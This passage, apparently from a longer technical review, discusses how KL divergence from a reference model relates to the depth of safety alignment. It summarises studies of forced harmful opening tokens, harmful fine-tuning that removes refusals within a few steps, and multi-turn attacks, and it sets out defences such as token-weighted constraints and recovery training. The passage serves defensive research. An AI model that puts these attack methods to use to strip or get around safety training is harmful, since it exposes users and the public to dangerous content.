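A total or an average also doesn't show which tokens account for the divergence. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the pretrained versions, which had no safety training. They measured the KL at each token of harmful answers to dangerous requests and found that it was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

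The opening of a response largely determines what follows. The Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its responses to dangerous requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When researchers made the pretrained model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. But when they made the chat model begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

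Qi and colleagues' explanation is that safety training rarely trains the policy to recover from a harmful start. People who write example responses would not naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's own responses, which almost never start harmfully once the policy has learned to open with a refusal.

It also means that a small change can undo the training. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. The bound on rare behaviour implies that a change of that size requires a divergence of at least 3.3 nats on those prompts, which could average as little as 0.011 nats per token over a 300-token response. A limit on the average KL per token can therefore look strict and still allow a model to stop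 refusing most harmful requests.

### Protecting the opening tokens

Qi and colleagues tested a fine-tuning method that restricts the first few tokens most. It multiplies each token's gradient by

2σ(−βₜ · d)

where σ is the logistic function, d is the rise in the token's log-probability since fine-tuning began, and βₜ sets the strength of the limit at position t. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as d grows. After a rise of 1 nat, it is 0.24 with βₜ = 2, but still 0.95 with βₜ = 0.1. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

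They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on harmful examples to see whether it stayed safe and, separately, on school mathematics to see whether it could still learn:

| Limit during fine-tuning | Harmful responses after harmful data | Accuracy after mathematics data |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| βₜ = 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| βₜ = 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 34.8% |
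| βₜ = 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Strong on the first five tokens only | 4.6% | 37.4% |

Strongly limiting divergence at every token kept the model safe but severely harmed its performance in mathematics. Limiting divergence mainly at the first five tokens kept it almost as safe and still let it learn most of what it could.

Part of the benefit came from raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, which the runs with a limit did and the runs without one did not. On harmful data, this warm-up did not help by itself, but the limit worked much less well without it. On harmless data, the warm-up accounted for nearly all the gain. After training on dialogue summaries, the model responded harmfully 23.4% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning, 3.8% with the warm-up alone and 3.2% with both the warm-up and the limit. The evidence for limiting divergence at the opening tokens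 therefore comes mainly from the tests with harmful data.

### When moving further makes a model safer

Qi and colleagues also tried to make safety training affect later parts of the response. They trained the Llama 2 chat model on 256 examples in which, half the time, the response began harmfully and then turned into a refusal. This increased the KL from the pretrained model at later tokens. After five forced harmful tokens, the retrained model continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. It remained vulnerable to deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data.

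Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, found the same association across several training methods. Their own method, W-DOOR, trains the model to refuse even after a harmful opening, gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for refusal, and lowers the probability of harmful answers. These are the success rates of two kinds of attack on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

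| Training | Forced harmful opening | Conversation over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| Supervised, with recovery examples | 7.1% | 51.1% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.7% |

DPO diverged least from the model without this safety training, and W-DOOR diverged most. Their resistance to forced openings followed the same order. The supervised method also spread its divergence more evenly over later tokens than DPO. Zhao and colleagues conclude that stronger robustness requires diverging further from the unaligned model. Their evidence is a correlation across a few methods that also differ in their losses and training examples. Divergence alone cannot make a model robust, since a model could diverge just as far by learning to answer every dangerous request. None of the methods did much against attacks spread over a conversation.

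*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar correlation within preference training. Its staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100 of a response, and was also more resistant to forced openings.

Safer models had diverged less from the reference model in the experiments on flawed advice but more in these, because the reference models were different. Kaczér and colleagues started from a safety-trained model and trained it on harmful examples, so staying close to the original preserved good behaviour. Zhao and colleagues were adding safety training and measured divergence from a model without it, so staying close would have preserved the weaknesses they wanted to remove. A developer who fine-tunes a model after safety training should therefore measure divergence from the safety-trained version, not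 the pretrained one.

### Coefficients, distances and targets

The experiments that varied the penalty's strength show the effect of a coefficient in a particular setup, not the effect of a given amount of divergence. Zhao and colleagues measured the divergence but did not control it.

None of these studies compared safety at equal KL. A direct test would train one model on flawed advice with a KL penalty and another without it, stopping the second when it reached the same divergence as the first. If the penalised model were safer, the penalty would improve safety more than early stopping does. This test is particularly worthwhile because early stopping has worked against emergent misalignment.

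None of them tested an adaptive KL target either. Qi and colleagues' weights depend on how far each token has moved, but no rule adjusts βₜ to reach a chosen divergence. The only safety result found for an adaptive target is Chai's small comparison of DualLoop-DPO with the untrained model, which does not show whether a fixed β would have done better or worse.
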